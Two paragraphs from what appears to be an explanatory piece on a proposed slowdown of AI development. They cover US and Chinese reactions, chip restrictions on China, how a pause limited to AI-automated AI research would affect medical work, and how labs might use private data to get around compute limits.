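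A slowdown might not help if a less careful developer caught up in the meantime. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that it doesn't pull ahead during a slowdown. The plan will be hard to make global because it would require China to both slow down and stay behind.

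A selective slowdown would delay medical progress less than a general one. The letter is about AI that automates AI research, and a waiting period on that use would leave hospitals free to train cancer models. Some medical progress would still arrive later, because scientists also use general-purpose models. Data access could undermine the slowdown, too. If governments limited computing power or the use of AI to build AI, labs would look for gains elsewhere, and private data would be an obvious source. A network that then opened company files to general-purpose models would help labs get around the limit, unless the agreement also covered data.
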